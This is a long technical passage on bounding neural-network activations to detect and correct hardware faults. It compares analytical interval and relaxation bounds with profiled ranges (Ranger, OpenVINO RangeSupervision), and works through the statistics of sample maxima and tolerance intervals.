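Each ratio reflects the looseness of a single layer, because de Bruin and colleagues took the input range of every layer from measurements. If each layer had started from the computed range of the layer before, the ratios would have multiplied to 2^45, or about 3.5 × 10^13. This product is somewhat too high, because the bit counts are whole numbers and interval arithmetic would roughly halve the limit in every layer that follows a ReLU. Even with a generous allowance for both, the final limit would probably be billions of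 times wider than the observed range (calculated for this reference).

### Operations that reset the range

The bounds stop growing at any operation that limits its own output, such as tanh, ReLU6, a quantiser or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation keeps each of its d outputs below √d in magnitude before the learned gain is applied, however large its inputs are. Bounds for the layers after such an operation can be computed from its output limit, without using the bounds for earlier layers.

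Batch normalisation does not have this effect, despite its name. In a trained network it multiplies each value by a constant and adds another constant, so the width of its output range is proportional to the width of its input range.

Layer normalisation and root-mean-square normalisation also limit the length of the whole output vector, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to √d. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a much better bound for the next weighted sum:

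|w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x‖

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight vector and the input vector. The inequality holds because the sum equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a cosine is never larger than 1.

If the layer with 512 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.04 comes directly after a root-mean-square normalisation with no gain, each input has magnitude at most √512 ≈ 22.6. The absolute weights sum to 20.5, which gives a bound of about 463. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the weight vector has length about 1.13, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives a bound of 1.13 × 22.6 ≈ 25.7, which is 18 times tighter (calculated for this reference). The first bound is looser because it allows all 512 inputs to have magnitude 22.6 at once, whereas an input vector of length 22.6 can have only one entry that large, with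 zeros everywhere else.

A learned gain can be included by multiplying each weight by the gain of its input and using the length of the resulting vector. If the normalisation also adds a bias to each output, the biases contribute a constant to the sum, which shifts both limits by the same amount. Weight normalisation, the training technique that Colbert and colleagues adapted for their overflow guarantee, makes the calculation even easier because in its original form it stores the length of each weight vector as a separate number.

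The sum reaches the Cauchy-Schwarz limit only if the input points in exactly the same direction as the weights. For an input in a random direction, the sum in the example is typically around 1.13, so the limit is still about 23 times the typical value. With 4,096 inputs, the ratio is 64 (calculated for this reference).

### Linear relaxation

Tracking how activations depend on each other also tightens the limits. Affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues recommend, writes each activation as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that lie between −1 and 1. When a neuron subtracts one activation from another, the shared terms cancel, and the result for the two expressions above is the correct [1, 3]. The method computes weighted sums exactly, but ReLU is not a straight line. Wherever a sum may be either positive or negative, the method approximates ReLU by a line and adds a new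 variable for the largest possible error. Each such neuron lengthens the expressions and slows the calculation.

Linear relaxation, the basis of most leading verification tools, encloses ReLU between two lines. If a sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

α × s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u × (s − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. By substituting these lines layer by layer, a program obtains an upper and a lower limit for any activation as linear functions of the network's input. Only then does it apply the worst-case rule, so terms that cancel have already done so.

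For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, and let a neuron compute a − b from a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). The true result rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there. Interval arithmetic bounds a by [0, 1] and b by [0, 0.5], so it bounds a − b by [−0.5, 1]. In the relaxation, a is simply x, since x is never negative. For b, l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5x, and with α = 1 the lower line is x − 0.5. The result is therefore at least x − 0.5x, which is never below 0, and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so the relaxation gives the exact range. With α = 0 the upper limit would be 1, which is why the better tools search for the best slope at each neuron (calculated for this reference).

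In a larger network, the gaps between the lines accumulate and the limits are no longer exact. Tools can tighten the limits further by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether a certain neuron's sum is positive or negative, and bounding each case separately. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* describes another option, solving an optimisation problem for each limit of each neuron.

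These methods all need far more computation than interval arithmetic. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, computing linear bounds for all layers takes as much work as running the network a number of times proportional to the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. A designer needs the bounds only once, so a calculation that takes days might be acceptable, but the size of the network is a harder constraint.

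An annual competition shows what the tools can currently attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark networks with up to 138 million parameters, the size of the image classifier VGG16. The benchmark devoted to vision transformers uses models with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers, and its designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Two other benchmarks include larger networks with vision transformer components, but these networks have only four or five inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting into cases. When users applied it to convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify, it still left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks unfinished after 1,000 seconds, including 14.33% of the tasks for the hardest network.

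Computing restriction bounds is also harder than most of these benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark, for instance, allows each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. Most neurons then stay on one side of zero, where ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. A restriction bound has to hold for every image the network may receive, and over that range many more neurons can be positive or negative depending on the image. One benchmark, a set of safety checks for control systems, does cover an entire input space, but its networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Linear relaxation may well provide useful restriction bounds for a small controller, but there is little reason to expect this for a large image classifier or a language model.

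### Detecting an error and replacing it

Because an analytical bound covers every permitted input, a value outside it is proof of a fault. A measured range gives no such proof.

The one qualification is that most of the calculations above assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds after every step, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Ladner and colleagues describe how this causes disputes in the competition when an output lies almost exactly on a limit, and they now treat violations of up to 0.0001 as a separate category. Krukowski and colleagues avoid the problem by computing their bounds with a software library that tracks rounding errors. Widening the limits slightly should be enough for a restriction bound. SIRA's integer ranges need no widening because integer addition is exact.

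No correct value, however unusual, can exceed a bound computed this way, so even a very loose bound can detect errors. In the ten-layer example, the limit was 1.3 × 10^10. A bit flip that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38 produces a value about 10^28 times that limit, and the program can then repeat the calculation.

Clamping to the same bound would barely help. It would replace 1.7 × 10^38 with 1.3 × 10^10, where the correct value was 0.5. Through a weight of 0.04, this would add an error of about 500 million to the next layer's sum, far larger than any other term (calculated for this reference).

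Replacing the faulty value with its analytical bound would also hide the fault from later checks. Each layer's computed range allows for every input within the previous layer's range, so once the faulty value is back inside its bound, all later activations will stay inside theirs unless another fault occurs. A program that uses loose analytical bounds should therefore recompute the value or take the replacement from another source, such as a measured range.

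A loose bound misses many errors even when used as an alarm. In a 32-bit float, flipping the second exponent bit of an activation of 3 gives 5.5 × 10^19, which exceeds the limit of 1.3 × 10^10, but flipping the fourth gives 196,608, which goes undetected. An activation of 0, very common after ReLU, becomes 2 when its top exponent bit flips, which is within almost any bound (calculated for this reference).

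In float16, the limit can be too large to detect any finite error. The format's largest finite number is 65,504, and the limit in the example passes 112,000 in the fifth layer, so no finite value can violate it from there on. The Cauchy-Schwarz limit of 25.7 would still catch a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768. Clamping to 25.7 would leave an error about 23 times the size of a typical sum in that layer, which is large but might be recoverable (calculated for this reference).

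## Bounds measured by running data through the network

Interval arithmetic gave a limit of 1.3 × 10^10 for the ten-layer example, but trained networks produce far smaller activations on real data. When Geissler and colleagues ran 143,000 ImageNet photographs through ResNet-50, no layer produced an activation above 45. Ranger and several later systems take their bounds from measurements like this.

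### The profiling procedure

Profiling takes five steps:

1. Choose the data. Take a random sample of inputs like those the network will process in use, normally from its training set, and set other inputs aside for a later check.
2. Give every layer that needs bounds a running minimum and a running maximum.
3. Run the fault-free network on the sample. After each input, lower a layer's minimum or raise its maximum if the layer has just produced a value beyond it.
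4. Use the final minimum and maximum as the layer's bounds.
5. Insert the clamps and run the network on the inputs set aside. Count the values outside the bounds and compare the accuracy with that of the unprotected network.

Ranger profiles only the activation functions. It copies their bounds to any pooling or reshaping operation that directly follows, since the outputs of such an operation stay within the range of its inputs. Where a network joins the outputs of two activation functions, Chen and colleagues use the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums.

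The program stores only two numbers per layer, however much data it processes. Chen and colleagues profiled 13 layers of the image classifier VGG16, so the program stored 26 numbers, even though a fault could corrupt any of more than 30 million values in a single run.

After ReLU the lower bound is normally 0, and Geissler and colleagues measured 0 in every layer they profiled. Layers without an activation function also produce negative values, so their lower bound has to come from the data too. Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Global Clipper*, needed such bounds for two object-detection transformers because range checks on the activation functions alone had let harmful errors through. They therefore also profiled the linear layers inside the attention blocks, using 20% of the training data.

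A running maximum permanently keeps any erroneously high value. If a bit flips during profiling and an activation comes out as 10^38, the layer's upper bound becomes 10^38 and no longer protects anything. A damaged image file can have a similar effect. *RangeAD* (2026), which describes a method for recognising abnormal inputs by their activations, recommends a high quantile over the maximum when the profiling data may contain abnormal examples. A simpler precaution against hardware faults is to rerun the input that set each layer's final maximum. A soft error will almost certainly not happen twice in the same place, and for VGG16 the check takes at most 13 extra runs.

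### Ranger on eight networks

Chen and colleagues profiled each of their networks with a random sample of about 20% of its training data. For VGG16, the largest of them, this meant 186,056 ImageNet images and about an hour of computing. They used the largest observed value as the bound, the cautious choice, and then measured accuracy on separate validation data with no faults present:

| Network | Task | Without Ranger | With Ranger |
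|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 99.20% | 99.20% |
| AlexNet | Small general images | 82.14% | 82.14% |
| VGG11 | Traffic signs | 99.74% | 99.74% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 64.72% | 64.72% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 62.66% | 62.66% |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 52.936% | 52.940% |
| Dave | Steering (average deviation) | 3.153 | 3.153 |
| Comma.ai | Steering (average deviation) | 12.640 | 12.640 |

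None of the eight networks lost accuracy. SqueezeNet gained 0.004 percentage points, or two of the 50,000 validation images (calculated for this reference). Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to clamping that happened to reduce a large value supporting a wrong label.

The clamps hardly ever acted, which explains most of this result. In VGG16, activations exceeded a bound in only 5 of 50,000 unseen cases, so clamping could have changed at most five answers (0.01%). Chen and colleagues add that networks usually tolerate a value trimmed to the bound, which is plausible but not needed to explain the VGG16 row.

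Geissler and colleagues followed the same procedure with 32-bit floating-point networks. Their upper bounds varied by layer, from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and 65 to 170 in AlexNet. They also retrained a ResNet-50 to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in traffic-camera images and profiled it with 83,000 of those images. Its upper bounds ranged from 1 to 19. Bounds measured on one trained network therefore do not apply to another, even when both have the same design.

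Geissler and colleagues saw no value outside the bounds in their fault-free tests. But the tests used only 1,000 ImageNet images from 20 classes and 1,100 traffic images, all of which the network had already classified correctly.

### What a sample maximum guarantees

How often should a healthy network exceed its measured bounds? There is an answer that needs no knowledge of the network at all.

Take one layer and note its largest activation on each of n profiled inputs. The upper bound is the largest of these n numbers. Now a new input arrives and adds another number. If the new input resembles the profiled ones, in the sense that all n + 1 inputs could equally well have arrived in any other order, then each of them is equally likely to have produced the largest number. The new input did so with probability 1/(n + 1). A tie for first place does not count as exceeding the bound, so ties can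 only reduce the probability:

P(the new input exceeds the layer's maximum) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

For several layers and many new inputs, the expected numbers of exceedances simply add up, even if the layers depend on each other. With L layers and N new inputs, the expected total is at most

L × N / (n + 1)

For VGG16 this is 13 × 50,000 / 186,057, or about 3.5. Chen and colleagues observed 5. If the layers were independent, 5 or more would occur by chance about 28% of the time, so the observation is consistent with the formula (calculated for this reference).

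The smaller test could reveal little about the true exceedance rate. By the same formula, a network with 50 protected layers and a profile of 143,000 images should produce at most about 0.35 exceedances on 1,000 new images, so zero was the most likely outcome. Zero would also be unsurprising if the true rate were as high as 0.3% (calculated for this reference).

*DeepGauge* (2018), which proposes measures of how thoroughly test data exercise a network, offers a separate check. It records a range for each neuron instead of each layer. For three small networks that read handwritten digits, it recorded the ranges on 60,000 training images and then ran 10,000 test images. The largest of a neuron's 70,000 values should fall among the test images one time in seven, so about 14.3% of neurons should exceed their training maximum at least once during testing. The observed shares were 13.5% in LeNet-4,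 14.9% in LeNet-5 and 38.5% in LeNet-1.

LeNet-1 has only 52 neurons, and 20 of them exceeded their maximum, where the formula predicts 7 or 8. One oddly written digit can push many neurons past their maximum together, which makes the share erratic in a small network. That may be the whole explanation, but the test digits could also differ from the training digits in a way that affects LeNet-1 more than the other two networks.

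The formula fits two larger classifiers less well. On 5,000 ImageNet test images, 4.6% of the neurons in VGG-19 and 4.7% of those in ResNet-50 exceeded their profiled maximum. If the profile covered the whole training set, which *DeepGauge* puts at more than 1.4 million images, the formula gives less than 0.4%. A profile of about 100,000 images would account for the difference (both figures calculated for this reference). Otherwise, the test images must have differed from the training images more than they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

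Separate bounds for each neuron are tighter than a shared bound for the layer, but having more bounds makes it more likely that a correct value will be clipped. *DeepGauge* counts 94,059 neurons in ResNet-50. With a profile of 186,056 images and one upper bound per neuron, the formula allows an average of 0.5 exceedances per healthy image, compared with 0.00007 for 13 layer bounds (calculated for this reference). *RangeAD* can tolerate occasional exceedances because it counts the neurons that are out of range and treats a higher count as stronger evidence of an abnormal input.

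### Why the range seems to converge

Chen and colleagues chose 20% of the training data because the measured ranges stopped growing well before that point. They plotted each VGG16 layer's range, as a percentage of its final range, against the amount of data, and the curves quickly approached 100%. The other networks behaved similarly.

Such a curve flattens whether or not the activations have an upper limit. By the argument above, the second input sets a new maximum with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and the i-th with probability 1/i. Over 186,056 images these probabilities add up to about 12.7, so a layer's maximum changes only about 13 times. The second half of the images accounts for only 0.7 of a change on average. Profiling the other 80% of the training data would have added about 1.6 changes per layer (calculated for this reference).

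The flat part of the curve therefore means that new maximums have become rare, but the next one could still exceed the current one by a large amount. The size of that increase depends on the network and the data, and the 1/(n + 1) formula does not account for it.

*DeepGauge* gives some idea of the size of the jumps, because it also counts how many neurons exceed their maximum by a margin. The margins are half a standard deviation and one standard deviation of the neuron's own output:

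| Network | Above the maximum | By more than half a standard deviation | By more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 14.9% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| VGG-19 | 4.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

A small margin removes nine tenths of the exceedances in LeNet-4 but only about a third in VGG-19, where nearly half of all exceedances are larger than a standard deviation. Li and colleagues widened their measured range by 10% in 2017. Widening the range probably helps, but a margin that works for a digit recognizer may be too small for a large classifier.

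### Correct values outside the range

Unlike a value outside an analytical bound, a value outside a measured bound may well be correct. The VGG16 result amounts to one out-of-range case per 10,000 images, or about one every five and a half minutes for a camera that delivers 30 images per second.

Soft errors are rarer than healthy out-of-range cases. Syed and colleagues quote an estimate that soft errors may make a system with 100 processor cores fail once every 1.5 hours. Even at that rate, there would be about 16 healthy out-of-range cases for every fault (calculated for this reference). Consecutive video frames look alike, so the healthy cases would come in bursts, but a system that made an emergency stop at each burst would still stop far too often. Ranger clamps out-of-range values instead, which is a milder response, so it can still be useful when most of the values it corrects are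 healthy.

### Tolerance intervals

The probability 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the samples a designer might have drawn. If the actual sample happens to contain no unusually large activations, new inputs will exceed its maximum more often than this average. A tolerance interval takes this into account. With a stated confidence, it contains at least a stated share of all inputs, including unprofiled ones.

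Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, give the formula for a sample maximum. If the maximum of n independent measurements is to cover a share γ of the population with confidence β, then n must satisfy

1 − γ^n ≥ β

To see why, consider the value below which exactly a fraction γ of the population lies. The sample maximum is below this value only if all n measurements are. Each measurement is below it with probability γ, and all n are below it with probability γ^n.

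The statistician Samuel Wilks introduced this approach in 1941. Germany's nuclear safety institute brought it into reactor safety in the early 1990s, and Blatman and colleagues use it for radioactive contamination, where a few measurements may have to represent a whole building. For one layer and 95% confidence, the formula gives these sample sizes (calculated for this reference):

| Share of inputs within the upper bound | Inputs to profile |
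|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

Lowering the bound on how often new images exceed a layer's maximum by a factor of ten takes ten times as much data. With the 186,056 images that Chen and colleagues used, a designer can be 95% confident that at most one new image in 62,000 exceeds a particular layer's maximum. To be 95% confident about all 13 layers at once, the designer has to allow one in 33,500 for each layer, for a total of about one image in 2,600, or 19 in 50,000 (calculated for this reference). At the speed Chen and colleagues report, 3 million images would take about 16 hours, so a designer is likely to run out of suitable images before running out of computing time.

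A designer who needs less coverage can use a lower-ranked value than the maximum. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that it tends to be overcautious because ranks are whole numbers. Suppose a designer profiles 300 inputs and wants to cover 95% of the population with 95% confidence. The tenth-largest value gives only 93.5% confidence, so the designer has to use the ninth-largest, which gives 96.6% (calculated for this reference).

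One could instead set the bound at, for instance, the mean plus three standard deviations. If activations followed a bell curve, only 0.13% of them would lie above that level. But activations after ReLU are lopsided, with many zeros and a long upper tail, and Blatman and colleagues warn that bounds derived from a bell curve can be too low for such data. Their paper also gives an inequality that holds for every distribution, but it guarantees only that at most 10% of values lie above that level. Matching the sample maximum's 1 in 186,057 with this inequality would require a bound 431 standard deviations above the mean (calculated for this reference).

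### When new inputs differ from the profiled ones

The 1/(n + 1) formula requires only that the inputs be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Tolerance intervals also require the inputs to be independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to monitors that read a language model's activations, makes this point about high-confidence limits.

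For example, suppose a company picks one of its cameras at random and uses it both for profiling and for the next image. The order of the images makes no difference, so the next one exceeds the maximum with probability at most 1/(n + 1). But the profile contains no data from the other cameras, so it can't justify a statement about all of them, however many images it includes. Video raises the same problem. At 30 frames per second, 186,056 frames cover 103 minutes (calculated for this reference) of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather. A designer would learn more from a few frames from each of many drives.

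Profiling with training data also slightly violates the assumption, because training fitted the weights to those images and not to later ones. The close match between 3.5 and 5 exceedances suggests that this hardly affected VGG16. A network that has memorised much of its training data might behave differently. Profiling with held-out data would avoid this problem.

Changes in the input are a larger concern. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) compares how noisy images and memory faults affect the distribution of activations. Noise shifts many quantiles slightly from the affected layer onwards, whereas a memory fault first shifts the maximum in its own layer by a large amount, and the shift then spreads to the other quantiles. A noisy camera might therefore repeatedly push activations just past their bounds in many places, and clamps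 would trim them slightly each time.

Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead the network, also raise the count. In *DeepGauge*'s experiments with ResNet-50, adding as many adversarial images as there were ordinary ones increased the share of neurons above their maximum from 4.7% to 13.1%. Doubling the number of ordinary images instead should at most double the share, to 9.4% (calculated for this reference). The effect depends on the attack, since another method raised the share only to 5.4%.

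If a healthy network in service exceeds its bounds much more often than the formula's L × N / (n + 1), the new inputs differ from the profiled ones, and the network needs a new profile. Any change to the network's weights also requires a new profile. Representative data is especially hard to choose for language models, because their users can enter almost any text.

### Percentiles of values and percentiles of inputs

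Designers who set the bound below the observed maximum usually describe it as a percentile, and the word can mean two very different things.

Chen and colleagues take percentiles of the activation values. Their 100% bound is the largest value in the sample, and their 99.9% bound is the level that 99.9% of the sampled values do not exceed. In a layer that produces 100,000 values per input, an average of 100 values per input exceed the 99.9% bound, so it may act on nearly every input.

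The other meaning is a percentile of inputs, where the designer records only the layer's largest activation for each input and takes the percentile of those maxima. A 99.9% bound then clips nothing in 999 of 1,000 inputs. If the 100,000 values were independent, achieving this with a percentile of values would require the 99.999999th percentile. Even the 99.999th would clip one value per input on average (calculated for this reference).

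Real activations are not independent, so the number of values above the bound can vary widely between inputs even when the average is 100. If one input in 100 produces 10,000 such values and the others produce none, the average is still 100, but the clamps heavily alter the activations for 1% of the inputs and leave the rest unchanged. The percentile of values is the same whether the large values are spread evenly or concentrated in a few inputs, so a designer who uses it should also count how many inputs are affected.

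If ReLU sets half of a layer's values to zero and the designer counts those zeros when setting a 99.9% bound, the bound cuts off the top 0.2% of the positive values (calculated for this reference).

The two meanings are the same when a neuron produces only one value per input and has its own bound, as when *RangeAD*'s method is applied to a fully connected layer, but they differ greatly in a convolutional layer with one shared bound.

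In the formulas above, n is the number of images, even though a profile of 186,056 images with 30 million values each contains more than 5 trillion values, because the values within an image depend on one another. Percentiles of inputs fit these formulas directly and need little storage. A percentile of values requires a histogram or a sample of the values, whereas percentiles of inputs for 13 layers require only 13 numbers per image, about 2.4 million in all (calculated for this reference).

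### Range supervision in OpenVINO

OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, for a time included a ready-made function for bounding activations by measurement. OpenVINO's *Protecting Deep Learning Model through Range Supervision* describes this experimental algorithm, called RangeSupervision, and refers to the papers by Chen and colleagues and by Geissler and colleagues. The user supplied a model and a dataset. The tool measured the bounds, added a clamp after every activation function of seven supported types, including ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh, and saved the protected model as a new file. It did not change the weights and, unlike Ranger, placed no clamps after pooling operations.

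By default, the tool measured the bounds with 300 randomly chosen images. According to the documentation, using more images makes the bounds more accurate but takes longer. The sample-size table shows that 300 images are just enough for 95% confidence that 99% of new inputs stay within one layer's upper bound. For a network with 13 protected layers, the formula gives a limit of 13/301 exceedances per input, so as many as one healthy image in 23 could trigger a clamp. Over 50,000 images, the limit would be about 2,160 exceedances, compared with 3.5 for a profile of 186,056 images (calculated for this reference).

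According to the documentation, clamping has a negligible effect on accuracy. That may still be true with such a small profile, since many of these clamps would change a value only slightly. But the clamps no longer act rarely enough to guarantee it, so it depends on how well the network tolerates them. Using more images required changing only one setting, and for most networks it would have taken minutes.

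In version 2023.0, OpenVINO deprecated the tool that contained RangeSupervision. OpenVINO's *Legacy Features and Components* lists the tool as discontinued since version 2024.0 and names the Neural Network Compression Framework as a replacement with the same functionality. The notice on the range supervision page recommends that framework only for quantisation.

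## Combining measured ranges with layer arithmetic

Profiling gives a range for one point in the network, and the arithmetic of the next operation can often turn it into a range for that operation's output. In Ranger, Chen and colleagues use this to avoid measuring after every operation.

### Ranger's insertion algorithm

The algorithm starts with a measured lower and upper bound for each activation function and goes through the network's operations from first to last:

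1. If the operation is an activation function, clamp its output to its own measured bounds.
2. If max-pooling, average-pooling or reshaping follows, clamp that output to the same bounds.
3. If a concatenation of two activation functions' outputs follows, clamp it to the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds.

Convolutions, fully connected layers and additions do not have their own clamps. Inserting the clamps took an average of 46 seconds per network on a laptop, and 320 seconds for VGG16.

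Pooling and reshaping cannot produce a value outside the range of their inputs, so the carried-over bounds are as tight as the measured ones. Concatenation loosens the check slightly because its inputs then share one range. If the inputs have ranges of 0 to 8 and 0 to 12, the shared range is 0 to 12, and a faulty value of 11 from the first input passes.

The earlier example of a fault that turns a 2 into 1,026 shows the benefit step by step. The network has a ReLU bounded at 10, then max-pooling, a convolution and a second ReLU bounded at 1,000. Each of the convolution's n kernels just multiplies its input by 1, and the fault occurs in the pooling step:

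| Output of | No fault | Fault, clamps after the ReLUs only | Fault, bound carried over to pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Max-pooling | 2 | 1,026 | 10 |
| Convolution | n copies of 2 | n copies of 1,026 | n copies of 10 |
| Second ReLU | n copies of 2 | n copies of 1,000 | n copies of 10 |

The carried-over bound reduces the error in every output from 998 to 8.

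The second clamp, after pooling, also doesn't reduce accuracy. The clamp after the first ReLU keeps every value within the measured range, so fault-free pooling cannot produce a value outside it, whatever the input image. If the second clamp changes a value, either a fault occurred after the first clamp or average-pooling introduced a tiny rounding error. Because the program enforces the measured bound, the inputs to the next operation are guaranteed to stay within it.

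The example's second bound is much looser than necessary, because a convolution with inputs of at most 10 and a weight of 1 cannot produce more than 10. A designer who calculated this limit could also clamp the convolution's output to 10, whereas Ranger would reduce a faulty value there only to 1,000.

### Residual additions

When a network adds two sets of activations, their lower limits add, and so do their upper limits. Umuroglu and colleagues use this rule in SIRA. If a residual connection carries values from 0 to 10 and the layers it bypasses produce values from −4 to 6, the sum lies between −4 and 16.

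Adding the limits of a skip connection to those of the layers it bypasses can give a wider range than the true one, because both depend on the same input. Suppose the bypassed layers compute −x/2 for x between 0 and 10. The sum x − x/2 lies between 0 and 5, but adding the limits gives −5 to 10.

The limits grow slowly if the designer measures the range of each block's bypassed layers. If the upper limit starts at 10 and each block adds at most 6, the limit is at most 106 after ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks (calculated for this reference). If the designer instead calculated the range of the bypassed layers from their inputs, each block would multiply the limit, and it would grow exponentially.

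### One calculated layer

The same approach works for a weighted sum. The layer used as an example earlier has 512 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.04 and half of its weights positive, so its worst-case sum is 10.24 times the largest input. The highest bound that Geissler and colleagues measured in ResNet-50 was 45. If profiling puts the layer's inputs between 0 and 45, the sum can reach about 461. Ten such layers in a row would give a limit of about 5.7 × 10^11 (calculated for this reference).

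The difference matters most in float16. A bit flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 exceeds the limit of 461, but no finite float16 value can exceed the ten-layer limit.

One step works better partly because it is exact for the ranges it starts from. Krukowski and colleagues note that interval arithmetic gives the smallest possible range for each output of a single linear layer, provided that the inputs can vary independently. A second calculated layer is less exact because its input ranges include combinations of values that the first layer can never produce. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, adding ReLU to a random two-layer network makes the ratio of the true range to the computed range about √2 times larger. With 500 neurons between the layers, the ratio with ReLU is roughly 8%, so adding a second calculated layer makes the range about 13 times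 too wide (calculated for this reference).

Measured inputs do not vary independently. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) illustrate this in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* with two neurons whose values rise and fall together. An unusual input can give each neuron a value within its own range even though that pair of values never occurs in normal data. A one-layer calculation has to allow for all such pairs, so its limit is usually looser than a measurement taken after the layer. When de Bruin and colleagues calculated ranges for AlexNet, starting each layer from measured inputs, the results were 4 to 128 times as wide as the observed ranges.

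A designer can use both limits by having the program clamp a value that exceeds only the measured limit and recompute one that exceeds the calculated limit. A profile whose recorded maximum exceeds the calculated limit must be corrupted, because no fault-free run could produce such a value.

The 2019 paper *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* similarly combines measurement with analysis to prove that a network is safe. It assumes that values at one layer stay within the range recorded there, and analyses only the layers after it. While the network runs, a monitor raises a warning if a value falls outside the range, in which case the proof does not apply to that input. Clamping the value to the range would keep the later layers within their proven limits, but the clamped value may be wrong.

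In some networks, ranges can be calculated through many steps without becoming too loose. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines recurrent models, which read a text token by token and update a stored state. It gives one token a small range and follows the effect over up to 1,024 later positions. In gated recurrent models, the computed range grew geometrically until it saturated, although the true effect faded. In Mamba and an S4D-type model, the computed range shrank along with the true effect.

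This is probably because these two designs update each entry of the state separately. If an entry starts at 0 and each step multiplies it by at most 0.9 and adds at most 1, it can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the text (calculated for this reference). Interval arithmetic finds this limit even though it ignores dependence between entries, because each update involves only one entry.

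### Ranges from batch normalisation

A network with batch normalisation already stores some measurements. During training, the operation rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The channel's outputs on the training data therefore have a mean of about β and a standard deviation of about |γ|, which gives the range

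β − k|γ| to β + k|γ|

for a chosen k. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, use k = 6 and raise the lower limit to 0 if a ReLU follows. With a shift of 0.5 and a scale of 1.2, the range after ReLU is 0 to 7.7. They needed such ranges to convert networks to 8-bit integers without access to any data.

How often a healthy value exceeds the range depends on the distribution. Nagel and colleagues assume a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Mobile-Cloud Inference for Collaborative Intelligence* (2023) supports this for ResNet models, whose batch-normalisation outputs looked approximately normal, and proposes clipping at k = 3. If a layer has 100,000 normally distributed values per image, about 135 values per image would exceed the upper limit for k = 3, and about one value per 10,000 images would exceed it for k =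 6. Without assuming a distribution, one can guarantee only that at most 2.7% of values, or 2,700 per image, exceed the limit for k = 6 (calculated for this reference).

Histograms reveal little about values six standard deviations from the mean, because in a bell curve only one value in a billion lies above the upper limit. The accuracy results are more reassuring. Using their full method, Nagel and colleagues produced an 8-bit MobileNetV2 that classified 71.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.7% for the original, and ResNet-18 stayed at 69.7%. They also report that many values of k worked about equally well. But they quantised each layer's activations with a single shared range, so these results don't show what a separate clamp for every channel would do.

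*Layer-Wise Data-Free CNN Compression* (2020) uses the same stored parameters but finds the two limits with a simple optimisation instead of fixing k. It repeats the search after adjusting the weights, because this changes the activations. *Data-Free Quantization with Accurate Activation Clipping and Adaptive Batch Normalization* (2022) warns that quantising a network can also shift its activations away from the stored statistics. For fault protection, these ranges are probably most useful when no suitable data are available, or as a check on a measured profile.

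### Sums of many independent terms

Worst-case limits assume that every term in a sum has the same sign. If the terms are independent and have a mean of zero, they mostly cancel. Their variances add, so the sum of n terms with the same standard deviation s has a standard deviation of √n × s. For 512 terms, that is about 22.6 × s.

A limit that holds with high probability can use this cancellation. If no term exceeds c in magnitude, then

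|sum| ≤ λ × √n × c

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−λ²/2). For λ = 6, the limit fails less than once in 30 million cases. With 512 terms it is 136c, compared with a worst case of 512c (calculated for this reference).

*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to rounding errors. For a layer with n inputs, the worst-case limit grows like n × u, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. The probabilistic limit grows like λ × √n × u. Both limits also include a term for the activation function.

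The limit improves by less than a factor of √n, because it has to hold for the whole network at once. For a network with a million weights, 99% confidence requires λ ≈ 6.2. Ignoring the activation function, the limit then falls from 512u to 140u for 512 inputs, and from 4,096u to 396u for 4,096 inputs. Beuzeville and colleagues set λ to 1 in their experiments. The formula guarantees nothing at that value, because its bound on the probability of failure, 2e^(−1/2), is greater than 1 (calculated for this reference).

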